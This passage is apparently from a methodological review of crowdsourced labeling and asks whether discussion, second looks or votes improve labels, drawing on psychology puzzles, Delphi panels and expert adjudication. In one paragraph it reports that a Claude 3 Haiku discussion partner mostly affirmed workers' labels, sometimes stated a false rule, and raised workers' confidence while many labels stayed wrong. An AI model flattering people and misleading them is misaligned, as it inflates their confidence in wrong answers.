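Per minute of worker time, the one-shot exchange gained about nine times as much as live discussion, assuming that each worker spent 225 seconds, or between four and five times as much if that is the total for both partners. Codenames discussions were shorter, at 124 seconds, and corrected more mistakes, so each additional right answer took about six minutes of worker time.

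These averages don't settle which method to buy, because spending more on one-shot work won't keep raising accuracy at the same rate. A worker who has read the opposing justification once will gain little from reading it again. The requester could instead spend the savings on more workers, since one discussed label costs about as much as six one-shot labels. Chen and colleagues simulated this and found that accuracy levelled off about five points below the live result. But the simulation relied on an experiment with only 12 one-shot workers, and the gap again amounts to about one sentence, so it is weak evidence that no amount of one-shot work could match live discussion.

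The researchers recommend discussion only for the hardest tasks, such as difficult test sets for machine learning or high-stakes decisions where someone will want an explanation as well as an answer. For ordinary training data, they think it may be cheaper to skip most quality control, including majority voting, and collect more labels with more mistakes in them. Their own figures support this advice. Spending three dollars to correct a wrong label may be reasonable in a test set, where the error can distort every later evaluation, but rarely in a training set of 10,000 sentences.

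### Attempts to make it cheaper

Chen and colleagues expected an asynchronous version, in which workers reply when it suits them, to cost much less because it would remove the waiting. Four years later, it was still only a proposal, and Chen (2023), in *Understanding and Addressing Uncertainty of the Crowd*, turned instead to reserving discussion for items on which people disagree strongly. Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Cicero.

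Another way to save money is to reuse what a discussion produces. In *Judgment Sieve* (2023), groups of two or three workers discussed their conflicting ratings and wrote a guideline for later raters. The researchers added five of these guidelines to the instructions for rating toxic comments and six to the instructions for rating word similarity. The cost of discussion then no longer grows with every label, but later workers can only read the guidelines, not question the people who wrote them, much as in a one-shot exchange.

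In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) replaced the human partner with Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic language model that is now several generations old. They told the model to question workers about their reasoning without arguing for a label or using outside knowledge. Each of 133 workers labeled one product review as sarcastic or not and one sentence as expressing a relation or not. The workers then discussed both items with the model and relabeled them. On the 21 relation sentences with known answers, accuracy rose from 53.5% to 64.8%. In Schaekermann and colleagues' live discussions between people, it had risen from 47.2% to 48.9% on the same sentences.

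The comparison makes the model look better than it should. The workers came from different platforms several years apart, and the data from the human discussions included labels that nobody had discussed, which lowers any measured gain. The model's result is also based on just 71 labels, of which 38 were right before the conversation and 46 after it.

On the other hand, unlike MicroTalk's questions, these sentences don't all have the same right answer. On the 45 of 71 labels where the relation was absent, workers went from 20 right to 29. On the 26 where it was present, they went from 18 right to 17. So the workers didn't simply become more willing to say "no", even though the model's output sometimes included the false claim that a sentence had to state the relation explicitly.

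The model's most common type of message approved the worker's label, and one worker compared the conversation to an echo chamber. Across both tasks, the share of labels in which workers expressed high confidence rose from 58% to 85%, even though about a third of the relation labels with known answers were still wrong.

Khadar and colleagues' design removed the need to wait for another person. They note that workers in the earlier human study spent up to four hours on ten items. Their own workers still took 15.4 minutes to label, discuss and relabel two items. That is nearly eight minutes per item, about twice as long as a Cicero worker spent discussing a sentence.

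## Is it the argument that changes labels, or only the second look?

A worker in one of these workflows looks at the item again, writes a reason for the first label, learns that someone chose differently, and reads or hears why. Any of these steps could improve the label, but they differ a lot in price. Asking a worker to look again costs a few cents and needs no partner, so if a second look were enough, a requester could skip the arguments.

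MicroTalk reports a five-point gain after workers read an opposing argument, but its figures don't separate the effect of the argument from the effects of taking a second look and learning that someone disagreed.

### Discussion, votes or a second look

Schaekermann and colleagues' experiment includes two of the missing comparisons. Schaekermann and colleagues divided the work into four stages of about 15 minutes each, starting an hour apart:

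1. Each worker labels ten texts alone, gives a confidence level, highlights the words that support the label and predicts whether other people will agree.
2. The software forms groups of three with one dissenter. Every member writes at least one comment about each disputed text in the group's chat.
3. The members return to the chat and comment at least once more. Each then privately chooses one of the two labels or "irresolvable".
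4. The members see each other's final answers and explain why they think the group did or did not agree.

Workers earned a dollar per stage and another two dollars for completing all four. Anyone with fewer than ten disputes got ordinary labeling tasks to fill the time, so workers could not shorten the job by guessing the popular answer in the first stage.

In one task, workers decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The researchers took reviews on which five earlier annotators had split three to two, and kept the 40 shortest. Sarcasm has no official definition, so these reviews have no known correct labels. In the other task, workers decided whether each of 40 sentences from the MicroTalk data expresses that a person lived in a place (LivedIn) or died there (DiedIn). Official guidelines define both relations, but only 25 of the sentences had known answers, so the researchers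 could test whether discussion made labels more accurate only on those 25.

The full workflow had 316 workers. Another 26 saw who had agreed and disagreed with them and then relabeled without discussion, and 24 relabeled without seeing anyone's vote. On the 25 sentences, labels given after discussion scored significantly higher than those from either of these groups, and higher than workers' first labels. The researchers found no detectable difference between first labels, labels after a second look and labels after seeing the votes. They concluded that the discussion had caused the improvement.

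### How much the comparison can bear

The score was F1, which combines two measures. Precision is the share of a worker's "yes" labels that are correct, and recall is the share of the sentences expressing the relation that the worker labeled "yes". F1 is their harmonic mean:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

F1 doesn't count correct "no" labels, so it can rise while accuracy falls. Suppose four of ten sentences express the relation. A worker who says "yes" to two of those four and to three of the other six has five labels right and an F1 of 0.44. A worker who says "yes" to everything has four right and an F1 of 0.57. Discussion could therefore have raised F1 just by making workers more likely to say "yes". The same problem applies to MicroTalk's sentences. The possibility that workers just said "yes" more often is hard to dismiss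 because Khadar and colleagues found that accuracy barely rose in these discussions, although their count included labels that nobody had discussed.

The scores also leave out every label that a worker changed to "irresolvable", because it is neither right nor wrong. Suppose five of ten workers are right, and two of the wrong ones switch to "irresolvable". Accuracy among the remaining eight is then 63%, up from 50%, though nobody has corrected a mistake. Workers did not have this option when they gave their first labels, so comparing scores before and after discussion may overstate the benefit of discussion. The comparisons with the two smaller groups are fairer if all three groups used the option about equally often, but workers who spent two rounds arguing with someone who wouldn't change their mind might well have used it more.

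The test was smaller than the figure of 316 workers suggests. It leaves out the sarcasm workers, and the degrees of freedom imply just 119 individual scores across the first labels and all three conditions. Each score is based on few sentences, since each worker labeled ten texts and only some had known answers. Random assignment with equal chances would not produce groups of 316, 26 and 24, although the paper describes the assignment as random. If the small groups ran at a different time, they may have attracted different workers.

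With two groups of 25, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a large effect, about 0.8 standard deviations. A second look, or seeing the votes, could therefore have helped moderately without the researchers noticing. Their direct comparison between discussion and vote information is better evidence, because it found a difference (p < 0.05 after correction for multiple tests) despite the small sample.

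Even so, the workers in the discussion had also written at least two comments on each disputed text and spent more time with it. The comparison makes it unlikely that votes alone explain the gain, but it can't separate the effect of hearing someone else's reasons from the effect of writing one's own.

### Puzzles with a short proof

Psychologists have separated the causes more cleanly, using puzzles that most people get wrong. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. In another, Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? Most people say they can't tell without knowing whether Linda is married, but the answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at unmarried Patrick, and if she isn't,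 married Paul is looking at her.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, gave the Linda puzzle to 215 Mechanical Turk workers. Each worker answered, wrote a justification, read another participant's justification for a different answer, and answered again. In pilots, about 5% of participants had changed their answer just while justifying it. The researchers therefore let workers revise their answer at that point and treated the revised answer as the starting one, to separate the effect of reading a justification from the effect of writing one.

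Of the 166 workers with the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one after reading the argument, and 62 of those could explain why it was right. None of the 19 workers who had understood the puzzle switched away from the right answer. An earlier experiment with 42 students in Paris, which included the bat and ball, gave similar results. Students corrected 18 of 40 wrong answers and abandoned none of 35 right ones.

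Confidence explained little of this. Among workers who were wrong, 42% of the more confident half switched, compared with 36% of the less confident half, and the difference was not significant. The researchers had chosen the arguments themselves, so they repeated the experiment with five randomly selected arguments for each side. This time 41 of the 83 workers who were wrong switched, and again none of those who were right did.

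A worker who reads an opposing argument also learns that another person gave a different answer. To test whether the logic mattered, Trouche and colleagues changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another *married* person. The answer now depends on whether Linda is married, which workers aren't told, so the old argument for "yes" is invalid. Workers read the same two arguments as before, one for each answer. Of the 26 who had correctly said "cannot be determined", one switched to another answer. With the original question, 21 of 50 workers who had wrongly given that answer switched. Because the argument was worded the same way in both versions, its wording alone can't explain why they did.

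Claidière, Trouche and Mercier (2017), in *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, told Mechanical Turk workers how 50 earlier participants had supposedly answered the Linda puzzle. None of the 59 workers who started with the usual wrong answer and saw only the vote count changed their answer, even when the count was 45 to 5 against them. When workers also saw an argument for each side, 62% of those who started with the wrong answer switched if the majority was right, and 47% switched if the majority was wrong. This difference was not significant, but with 61 workers the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the majority.

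The quality of the argument mattered too. In another experiment, some workers read a complete argument for "yes" and others read an incomplete one, such as a remark that Linda's marital status makes no difference. Both groups saw the same answer, but 50% of the workers who had answered wrongly switched after the complete argument, compared with 22% after the incomplete one.

People sometimes accept an answer without being given a reason. When the experimenters told workers the correct answer, 39% of those who had been wrong adopted it, and 78% did when the answer came with an argument. But only 7 of the 22 who had accepted the bare answer could then justify it fully, compared with 25 of the 40 who had also read the argument. That difference matters as much as the difference in how many switched if a requester wants workers to justify their labels to the next worker.

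### Groups that talk and groups that only look

Claidière and colleagues also compared repeated answers, other people's answers and discussion in one experiment. They divided 226 first-year students in Lyon into 12 groups averaging 19 people. Everyone first answered alone five times, after 20 seconds and then at one-minute intervals. Students in six groups could then discuss the puzzle with their neighbors, while those in the other six could look at their neighbors' answers but not speak. The researchers told all the groups to work towards a consensus, and the students kept writing down an answer every minute.

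The table uses the researchers' estimates to show how the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) change each minute. A value of 1 means no change, and 2 means the odds double every minute.

| Change in odds per minute | Bat and ball | Linda puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, before discussion | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| Alone, before silent viewing | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Viewing neighbors' answers in silence | 1.2 | 1.0 |
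| Discussing with neighbors | 2.5 | 2.5 |

More time was enough for students to correct themselves on the bat and ball problem. Without the solo phase, that improvement would have looked like an effect of whatever came next. On the Linda puzzle, more time working alone made answers worse. Claidière and colleagues suggest that students were almost guessing after 20 seconds and later settled on the answer that seemed obvious.

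Seeing the neighbors' answers did not speed up the improvement on either puzzle. This makes it less likely that workers improved on Cicero's word puzzles because a partner's answer prompted them to check their own, rather than because of the partner's argument. Anyone who sees "5 cents" on a neighbor's sheet can check it in a few seconds, yet few students seem to have done so. But students with a wrong answer most often rated their confidence ten out of ten. People who are that sure have little reason to check, and a crowd worker who is unsure of a label might respond to votes quite differently.

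Discussion worked even when very few students started with the right answer. In one group, it worked with only two of 14. But usually at least one student has to start with the right answer. In another group, nobody had it before the discussion, and nobody had it afterward.

Trouche and colleagues found similar results in smaller groups. They had 98 Swiss students solve the Linda puzzle alone and then in groups of three to five, and analyzed 22 of the 25 groups. The share of right answers rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups that contained a student with the right answer adopted it, including five in which that student faced unanimous opposition. In four of the 11, another member was more confident than that student. Three more groups found the answer although no member had started with it.

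The count of 11 out of 11 leaves out a group that did not adopt the right answer even though a member had it. The group objected that "married" and "not married" may not cover everyone, since a widower or someone in a civil union might be neither. The researchers left it out because they considered the objection defensible. A requester cannot exclude such cases, because arguments about where a category ends are a normal part of labeling.

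Confidence had more influence on one of three arithmetic problems that the researchers gave to 151 French fifth graders. On two of the problems, 14 of the 15 groups that included a child with the right answer adopted it. On the third, about a stamp collector's trades, only 8 of 13 did, and confident children with a wrong answer often persuaded their group. The children who had solved it could explain their solution, so people do not always accept a valid argument, even when they are all able to understand it.

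### When nobody can prove the answer

The best move in a chess position is harder to demonstrate in a short chat. In *DELICHESS*, Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues (2026) recruited 107 groups of two to five players online. For each puzzle, every player chose one of five moves alone, discussed the position with the group by text, and then chose again. Each group did three puzzles, giving 321 discussions. The researchers scored each move by its reciprocal rank: 1 if the chess program Stockfish ranked it best of the five, 1/2 if second, and so on down to 1/5.

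The average score rose only modestly after discussion, from 0.473 to 0.552. Choosing at random would average (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5)/5, or 0.457, so the players started out barely better than guessing. The group's score rose in 157 discussions, fell in 114 and stayed the same in 50.

In 52 cases, the best move started as a minority choice and became the group's most common final answer. In another 60, at least one player had chosen the best move, but the group's most common final answer was a different one. This looks very different from the puzzle groups, where a single right member nearly always prevailed. One reason may be that many players had picked the best move by luck and so had no good argument for it. Trouche and colleagues had deliberately excluded such cases by counting an answer as right only if its justification was also right.

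The gains were largest on tactical puzzles (0.118), where a forced sequence of moves wins material or gives checkmate, so a player can spell out the argument move by move. The gain on endgames (0.023) was not distinguishable from zero. These results fit the idea that discussion helps most when someone can show why an answer is right, although the puzzle types also differ in other ways.

Zhu and colleagues had no group that chose twice without talking, so some of the improvement may come from the second attempt. Groups that gave more reasons improved more, but they also wrote more overall. After adjustment for discussion length and starting score, the proportion of messages that gave reasons did not reliably predict improvement.

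### Second estimates in Delphi panels

Delphi organisers face the same question when they decide whether to send panelists a median, a set of reasons or both. Rowe and Wright (1996), in *The impact of task characteristics on the performance of structured group forecasting*, compared three Delphi-like procedures, one of which gave panelists no feedback between rounds. Forecasts became more accurate in all three. The researchers thought different processes produced the improvements, but a requester who saw only the before-and-after figures could easily have credited the feedback with an improvement that also occurs without it.

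*The Delphi Method, IV* (Dalkey, Brown and Cochran, 1970) reports an older RAND experiment in which two groups answered 20 general-knowledge questions and could revise their answers after feedback. Telling respondents their own percentile within the group worked no better than giving them the median and quartiles. Adding a relevant fact about the question to the median and quartiles made the revised answers significantly more accurate, and respondents changed more of them. However, the organisers supplied these facts, which makes them more reliable than a panelist's argument, which may be wrong.

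Other Delphi studies make related comparisons but don't settle the question. Meijering and Tobi (2016) gave some experts rationales alone and others rationales with summary statistics, but they measured drop-out, opinion change and agreement, not accuracy. Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) did measure accuracy, in a forecasting experiment reported in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*. Group size, and so the number of opinions on the screen, affected how likely people were to change a forecast but not how much the forecasts improved.

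### Having a partner at all

Expecting a discussion may also make workers more careful beforehand, which could explain the more accurate first labels in MicroTalk. Ho and Yin could check this in their experiment with pairs because they recorded each worker's answer before the chat. Workers with a partner spent 21 seconds on a dog photograph before answering, compared with 16 seconds for workers on their own, but their first answers were not significantly better. The first answers for license plates were not significantly better either. Workers with a partner made significantly fewer errors before talking only in audio transcription (p = 0.010).

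In all three tasks, the same workers made significantly fewer errors after the chat than before it. Care taken before the chat can't explain that improvement. Nobody in the experiment reconsidered an answer alone, so a second look might explain at least part of it. Partners also saw each other's answers when the chat began, so workers learned their partner's answer just as they got the chance to ask about it.

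For a license plate or an audio clip, the partner's answer is itself useful because it gives the worker a specific reading to check against the image or sound. In one chat, two workers who were initially sure of only a few letters on a plate worked out the rest by proposing guesses and zooming in. Talking helped them, but this was more like solving the task jointly than one person persuading another.

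Together, the experiments show that reasons matter when a reader can check them immediately. On the Linda puzzle, votes had no effect, incomplete arguments had some effect, and complete arguments had twice as much. A LivedIn argument can be just as persuasive when it points to a rule the other worker has overlooked, as with Bush and his secretary of state. When workers know the rules but disagree about how strongly a sentence must imply a claim, the argument is more like the one about widowers.

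In labeling, the evidence that reasons add something beyond votes comes mainly from Schaekermann and colleagues' small and rather fragile comparison. A requester could cheaply run a better test by taking workers who disagree with a stored label and randomly assigning them to look again, to see the stored label, or to see that label with its justification. The sentences would need to include equal numbers of true and false claims, so that a general drift towards "yes" would not be mistaken for an improvement.

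## Which disagreements does discussion resolve?

Discussion can correct a worker who has forgotten the rule about national officials. It is less clear how it could help two workers who both know what a product review says but disagree about whether it is a joke. Schaekermann and colleagues wanted to know which disagreements discussion can settle, so they had to give workers a way to report that discussion had failed.

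That was the purpose of the "irresolvable" option in the final, private answer. The researchers counted an item as resolved only if all three group members chose the same one of the two labels. The item stays unresolved if one member chooses "irresolvable" and the other two agree on a label, or if all three choose "irresolvable". The definition doesn't require the shared label to be correct.

### What workers blamed

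Workers could explain a disagreement by choosing any of six sources, or by writing their own:

- **Fuzzy definition:** people have different definitions of sarcasm, or of the relation, in mind.
- **Missing context:** the text leaves out something important, such as what the product is or who the person is.
- **Contradictory evidence:** some features of the text point to one label and some to the other.
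- **Important details:** the text contains relevant details that other people could easily miss.
- **Expertise needed:** someone with more knowledge might see something that the worker can't.
- **Subjective case:** the answer depends heavily on personal preference and taste.

Workers named the sources of disagreement before the discussion, if they expected others to disagree with them, and again afterwards. The table shows the sources that workers named at significantly different rates in the two tasks.

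| Source | Relation, before | Sarcasm, before | Relation, after | Sarcasm, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing context | 49% | 4% | 24% | 4% |
| Contradictory evidence | 18% | 43% | 11% | 23% |
| Fuzzy definition | no significant difference | no significant difference | 28% | 43% |

A sentence taken from a longer text often doesn't explain who a person is, whereas a review can contain both praise and mockery. Still, it is odd that so many workers named missing context in the relation task, because the instructions told them not to draw inferences from information outside the sentence. Discussion may have reminded workers of this rule, which could explain the drop from 49% to 24%. But the two figures don't cover the same workers, since only those who expected a dispute had to name a source beforehand.

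Workers initially disagreed more about sarcasm in the reviews than about the relation sentences. Schaekermann and colleagues measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone chooses the same label and 1 when workers split evenly. The average was 0.85 for the reviews and 0.61 for the relation sentences, equivalent to splits of about 72 to 28 and 85 to 15.

Workers were poor at predicting these disputes. Their balanced accuracy at predicting whether people would disagree was 61% in the relation task, where guessing gives 50%, and no better than guessing in the sarcasm task. In fewer than 1% of their predictions, workers expected most people to disagree with the label they had chosen. Asking workers which items need discussion would therefore do little to help a requester save money.

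### The odds of resolving an item

The workflow produced 418 group discussions. The researchers discarded 110 because too many members, or the dissenter, had dropped out. In 206 of the remaining 308, two workers disagreed with a third. The other 102 were between two workers, because a member of the majority had left.

They then fitted a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds that a group resolves its item:

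$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_k x_k$$

Raising $e$ to the power of a coefficient gives an odds ratio, the factor by which the odds change when its predictor rises by one. Each source of disagreement is measured as the proportion of the group who named it after the discussion, so its odds ratio compares a group in which everyone named it with one in which nobody did. The intervals in the table are calculated from the published standard errors.

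| Comparison | Coefficient | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone names "subjective case", against nobody | −2.16 | 0.12 | 0.02 to 0.59 |
| Everyone names "contradictory evidence", against nobody | −1.48 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.81 |
| Everyone names "fuzzy definition", against nobody | −1.45 | 0.23 | 0.08 to 0.66 |
| All members write equally much, against one writing almost nothing | −1.49 | 0.23 | 0.06 to 0.84 |
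| Two against one, compared with a pair | −0.67 | 0.51 | 0.27 to 0.98 |
| Sarcasm task, compared with relation task | 0.61 | 1.84 | 0.91 to 3.7 |

If a group has a 70% chance of resolving an item when no member calls it subjective, that chance falls to 53% when one of three members does and to 21% when all three do. Missing context, important details, a need for expertise, and overlap between the passages opposing workers highlighted were not selected for the model.

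The 70% figure is invented, because the paper does not report the overall share of items that groups resolved. It does report a test of how often trios ended on their original majority's label, and the test statistic is consistent with either 63 or 73 of 136 trios doing so. At least 46% of those trios must therefore have resolved their item, and the share is higher if any trios adopted the dissenter's label.

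The regression also seems to cover fewer than 308 groups, since 136 is well short of the 206 trios in the full data. Schaekermann and colleagues ran up to 16 discussions on each of the ten most ambiguous texts per task, and they say their analysis of resolution is based on these discussions. If the regression uses only these, its odds ratios come from about 20 texts, and a few peculiar reviews could strongly affect them. Workers who stayed past the first stage took part in about three discussions each on average, but the regression treats every discussion as a separate observation. A stepwise procedure also selected the predictors that fitted best, which makes them look more reliable than they are.

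### Why equal discussions failed more often

Schaekermann and colleagues were surprised that groups whose members wrote equal amounts were less likely to agree, since people usually consider balanced participation good. But the word counts may depend on whether the group agrees. A worker who is quickly persuaded writes "good catch" and stops, while two workers who can't persuade each other both keep writing. If that explains the finding, a requester couldn't speed up agreement by making one member write less.

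They also expected that a lone dissenter might give in faster than either member of a pair, and suggest that three people find it harder to coordinate than two. Much of the difference would arise without any such difficulty, because a trio has one more worker who might answer "irresolvable". If each worker has a 10% chance of giving that answer, a pair avoids it 81% of the time and a trio 73% of the time. Even if every other discussion ended in agreement, the trio's odds of resolving the item would be 0.63 times the pair's, compared with 0.51 in the regression. Pairs also formed only when a worker dropped out, so they may have differed from the trios in other ways.

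The sarcasm task has a positive coefficient, even though workers blamed fuzzy definitions and contradictory evidence more often for sarcasm and both made agreement less likely. The coefficient can still be positive because the regression compares sarcasm and relation groups that named the same sources of disagreement equally often. To compare the tasks as they were, we have to include the difference in sources. Fuzzy definitions came up 15 percentage points more often in the sarcasm task and contradictory evidence 12 points more often, which together lower the log odds of agreement by about 0.40. That leaves 0.21 in favor of sarcasm, or an odds ratio of about 1.2, which is close to no difference.

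Workers could agree about sarcasm without an official definition. Some commented that a second reading had made the joke obvious, while others complained that nobody had told them what counts as sarcastic. In the relation task, by contrast, workers said that the definition of LivedIn had settled the matter.

### Resolving an item correctly

A second regression, limited to resolved items with known answers, predicts whether the group agreed on the right answer. Groups were more likely to be right if they blamed their disagreement on missing context (odds ratio 18) and less likely if they blamed it on a lack of expertise (0.02) or if their members wrote equal amounts (0.03).

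These ratios are too imprecise to take literally. The 95% interval for missing context runs from 1.1 to almost 300, and all three results are only just significant. Their directions are plausible, though. Workers who notice that a sentence leaves something out are reading it the way the guidelines require. Workers who say that the item needs an expert may not have understood it. And a discussion in which one member does most of the talking may reach the correct label because that member explains the relevant rule and the others accept it.

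### Explanations after the fact

Both regressions use the sources of disagreement that workers named after the discussion, when they gave their final label. A worker who has just failed to persuade two other workers has good reason to conclude that the question is subjective, and may also call it subjective to justify choosing "irresolvable". The odds ratio of 0.12 may therefore reflect how workers explain a failed discussion rather than which items lead to one.

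The researchers had also asked workers about sources of disagreement before the discussion, when its outcome could not have influenced their answers. A regression on those answers would have been a better test, though an incomplete one, because workers who expected agreement had not named any sources.

The payment scheme also complicates the results. The promised 50-cent bonus required the whole group to give the expert answer, so a worker who held out could cost the other two members money as well. The expert answer could in principle be "irresolvable", but only a few items had an expert answer at all. In the end, the researchers paid every group that had agreed on one of the two labels. Workers who doubted their own label had a reason to give in, which probably raised the share of resolved items. The effect on the odds ratios is less clear. Workers who consider an item a matter of taste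 give up little by conceding, so the bonus should have made subjective items easier to resolve.

### Disagreements between experts

Medical researchers often ask experts to settle their disagreements, and some report how many remain. The largest of these studies, *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019), divided 36 sleep technologists into 12 panels of three. Each panel classified 30-second windows of one patient's overnight brain-wave and other recordings into five stages of wakefulness and sleep.

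The panels disagreed about 4,543 of 10,349 windows (44%). The technologists then took turns reviewing the disputed windows. They saw everyone's current labels and reasons, chose a label and cited at least one of 36 rules from the official guidelines. Each technologist had one turn, so whoever went first could not reply to later objections. After three turns, the exchange had resolved 63% of the disagreements, leaving 1,667 windows in dispute, and had raised full agreement from 56% of all windows to 84%.

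A panel was more likely to stay divided if its members had different levels of experience (odds ratio 1.8) or if only some of them had switched on a filter that changes how the signal looks (odds ratio 2.3), so that they were not all seeing the same picture. Windows in which the signal changed a lot from moment to moment were also harder to resolve (odds ratio 1.7). A technologist has to give such a window a single stage even if the patient passes from one stage to another halfway through.

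Disagreement about slow-wave activity was by far the strongest predictor, multiplying the odds that a case remained unresolved by about 167. The researchers conclude that disputes over particular features best explain why experts fail to agree. But they recorded such a dispute whenever some members of a panel cited a feature and others did not. Slow waves mark the deepest stage of sleep, so a technologist who chooses that stage will cite them, and one who chooses a lighter stage will usually cite something else. The predictor therefore partly measures whether the panel still disagreed.

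It is unclear whether requiring experts to cite rules helps them agree. *Capturing Expert Arguments from Medical Adjudication Discussions in a Machine-readable Format* (Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues, 2019) describes a pilot with 18 technologists in which three panels wrote free-form reasons and three cited rules. Agreement rose from about 66% to 83% in the free-form panels, which resolved roughly half of their disagreements, and from about 63% to 86% in the rule-citing panels, which resolved roughly three-fifths. However, all the free-form panels had healthy patients and all the rule-citing panels had patients with Parkinson's disease, so the patients could account for the difference.

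Other studies report very different rates of resolution. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum-disease specialists discussed the 12 cases on which they had disagreed, settled five and passed the other seven to a third specialist. In *An assessment of the informative value of data sharing statements*, two experts classified the data-sharing statements of 200 clinical trials, disagreed about 61, and settled all 61 in two online meetings chaired by another expert.

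Data-sharing statements may well be easier to label than gums, but the procedures also differ in what happens when people can't agree. A meeting with a chair and a list of 61 items puts pressure on both sides to settle. The gum specialists could leave a hard case to a colleague, and the sleep technologists could keep their label when their turn came. A high resolution rate may therefore mean only that the participants had no easy way to keep disagreeing.

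Experts may still classify differently after settling individual cases together. In *Diagnostic interobserver variability of atypia assessment in columnar cell lesions*, breast pathologists held two consensus meetings about a type of abnormal cell. Agreement between pairs of pathologists was most often only "fair" both before and after the meetings, although some pairs improved.

### Measuring the disagreement first

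If some disagreements are unsuitable for discussion, a requester would want to identify them before paying workers to discuss them. *Judgment Sieve* describes a workflow that tries to do this by measuring ambiguity (uncertainty within one worker) separately from disagreement (a difference between workers, who may each be certain).

An ordinary rating can't tell these apart, so workers mark a range of acceptable ratings instead of a single point. Let worker $i$ mark the range from $l_i$ to $u_i$ on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $N$ be the set of workers who rate the item. The ambiguity score is the average width of the ranges:

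$$M_a = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N}(u_i - l_i)$$

For disagreement, the software computes what share of worker $i$'s range overlaps with worker $j$'s. Wide ranges overlap more often by chance, so it subtracts the overlap expected if $j$'s range had landed at random, which is approximately its width. It sums the results over all other workers, averages them over everyone and reverses the sign:

$$M_d = -\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N}\sum_{j \neq i}\left[\text{overlap}_{ij} - (u_j - l_j)\right]$$

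Two workers might each rate how toxic a comment is by marking a range. If one marks 0.1 to 0.8 and the other 0.3 to 1.0, ambiguity is 0.7 and disagreement is about −0.01, roughly what chance would produce. If they instead mark 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.6 to 0.8, ambiguity falls to 0.2 and disagreement rises to 0.2.

The workflow sends items with high ambiguity to a step that adds context, because people who lack information can't supply it by talking to each other. It sends items with high disagreement to discussion, because workers who are sure of their ratings may be using different criteria, and more information about the item wouldn't change that. An item with both gets context first.

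This plan is sensible, but the disagreement score doesn't quite measure what it needs to. If the two workers were even surer and further apart, marking 0.10 to 0.12 and 0.88 to 0.90, their disagreement score would fall from 0.2 to 0.02, because two ranges that narrow would rarely overlap by chance. The score would be the same if they had marked 0.10 to 0.12 and 0.13 to 0.15, where they hardly disagree. With more workers, a split between two camps, even or uneven, still counts as less disagreement when the camps are surer. The workflow is therefore most likely to overlook confident opponents, the workers discussion is meant for.

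### What context and guidelines changed

The researchers tested the workflow on 50 pairs of words, which workers rated for similarity, and 50 comments from Wikipedia talk pages, which workers rated for toxicity. Workers first rated the items without context. New workers then rated them with context, which was a sentence using each word for the word pairs and the comment being replied to for the Wikipedia comments. Another set of workers rated the items using guidelines that the discussion groups had written. Each item received five ratings per condition.

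On the five most ambiguous items in each task, context reduced ambiguity by 21.4% for word pairs and 25.7% for comments. On the five items with the most disagreement, the guidelines reduced disagreement by 22.2% for word pairs and 11.2% for comments. All four reductions were significant.

Some of this improvement would have happened anyway, because items that score highest in one round of noisy ratings tend to score lower in the next, even if nothing has changed. The researchers partly address this by checking the mismatched intervention, which should benefit from the same effect but produced no significant reduction. However, they also found no significant difference between the two interventions, so the experiment doesn't establish that the matching one worked better.

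The guidelines are also only indirect evidence of what discussion can resolve. The workers who used them to rate the items had not taken part in the discussions, and the researchers did not measure whether the discussion participants ended up agreeing.

In several cases, an intervention seems to have increased uncertainty:

- On the word pairs with the most disagreement, the guidelines significantly increased ambiguity. One guideline said that antonyms such as "light" and "dark" count as similar. The researchers suspect that such rules made workers consider more possible connections between the words, and so become less sure.
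- When all 50 items had context, average disagreement rose by 2.06% for word pairs and 3.54% for comments, although neither increase met the researchers' threshold for significance. Workers who can see what a comment replies to may understand it better and then discover that they differ over what counts as toxic.
- When all 50 items had the guidelines, both kinds of uncertainty rose slightly in both tasks, again not significantly.

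The researchers tested the complete workflow by simulating it from the ratings they already had. They used the ratings with context for the most ambiguous tenth of the items and the ratings with guidelines for the tenth with the most disagreement, unless an item already had context. Other items kept their original ratings. Average ambiguity and disagreement fell in both tasks, by as much as 8.7% for disagreement about word pairs and 6.4% for ambiguity about comments. None of the overall reductions was significant, but the researchers point out that ratings had changed for at most a fifth of the items.

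Even these small reductions are probably overestimates. The simulation replaces the highest scores with new ones and keeps all the low ones, so the average would tend to fall even if context and guidelines had no effect. A fair comparison would replace the same items' scores with scores from a second set of ordinary ratings. The simulation also applies the guidelines only to the disputed items, but the workflow adds them to the instructions for every item, and they did not help when applied that way.

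### Disagreements that need no resolution

Sometimes two workers give different labels and both are right. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) collected Reddit threads in six languages and asked three annotators per language what each comment implied. If a comment had a toxic implication, the annotators recorded, among other things, who the implication was about, whether it was negative, and whether it concerned behavior or character.

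The English annotators then went back over 47 comments that they all considered toxic, most of which they had described differently in some respect. They sorted the differences by cause and corrected those that were errors. Schouten and colleagues call a difference "orthogonal" if the annotators accepted that all the answers were correct, "subjective" if they disagreed but still considered the other reading valid, and "disjunct" if they could not reconcile the answers in any of these ways. The annotators set aside differences that merely followed from an earlier one.

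One comment accused the Belgian police of brutality at a protest. One annotator recorded that the police had behaved badly compared with the protesters. The others recorded the bad behavior without the comparison, so their answers were compatible with the first. Another comment proposed putting Antifa and the Proud Boys, a far-right group, in the same jail cell to fight it out. One annotator took this to mean that both groups would behave badly and another that both would come to harm, and they could not reconcile the two readings.

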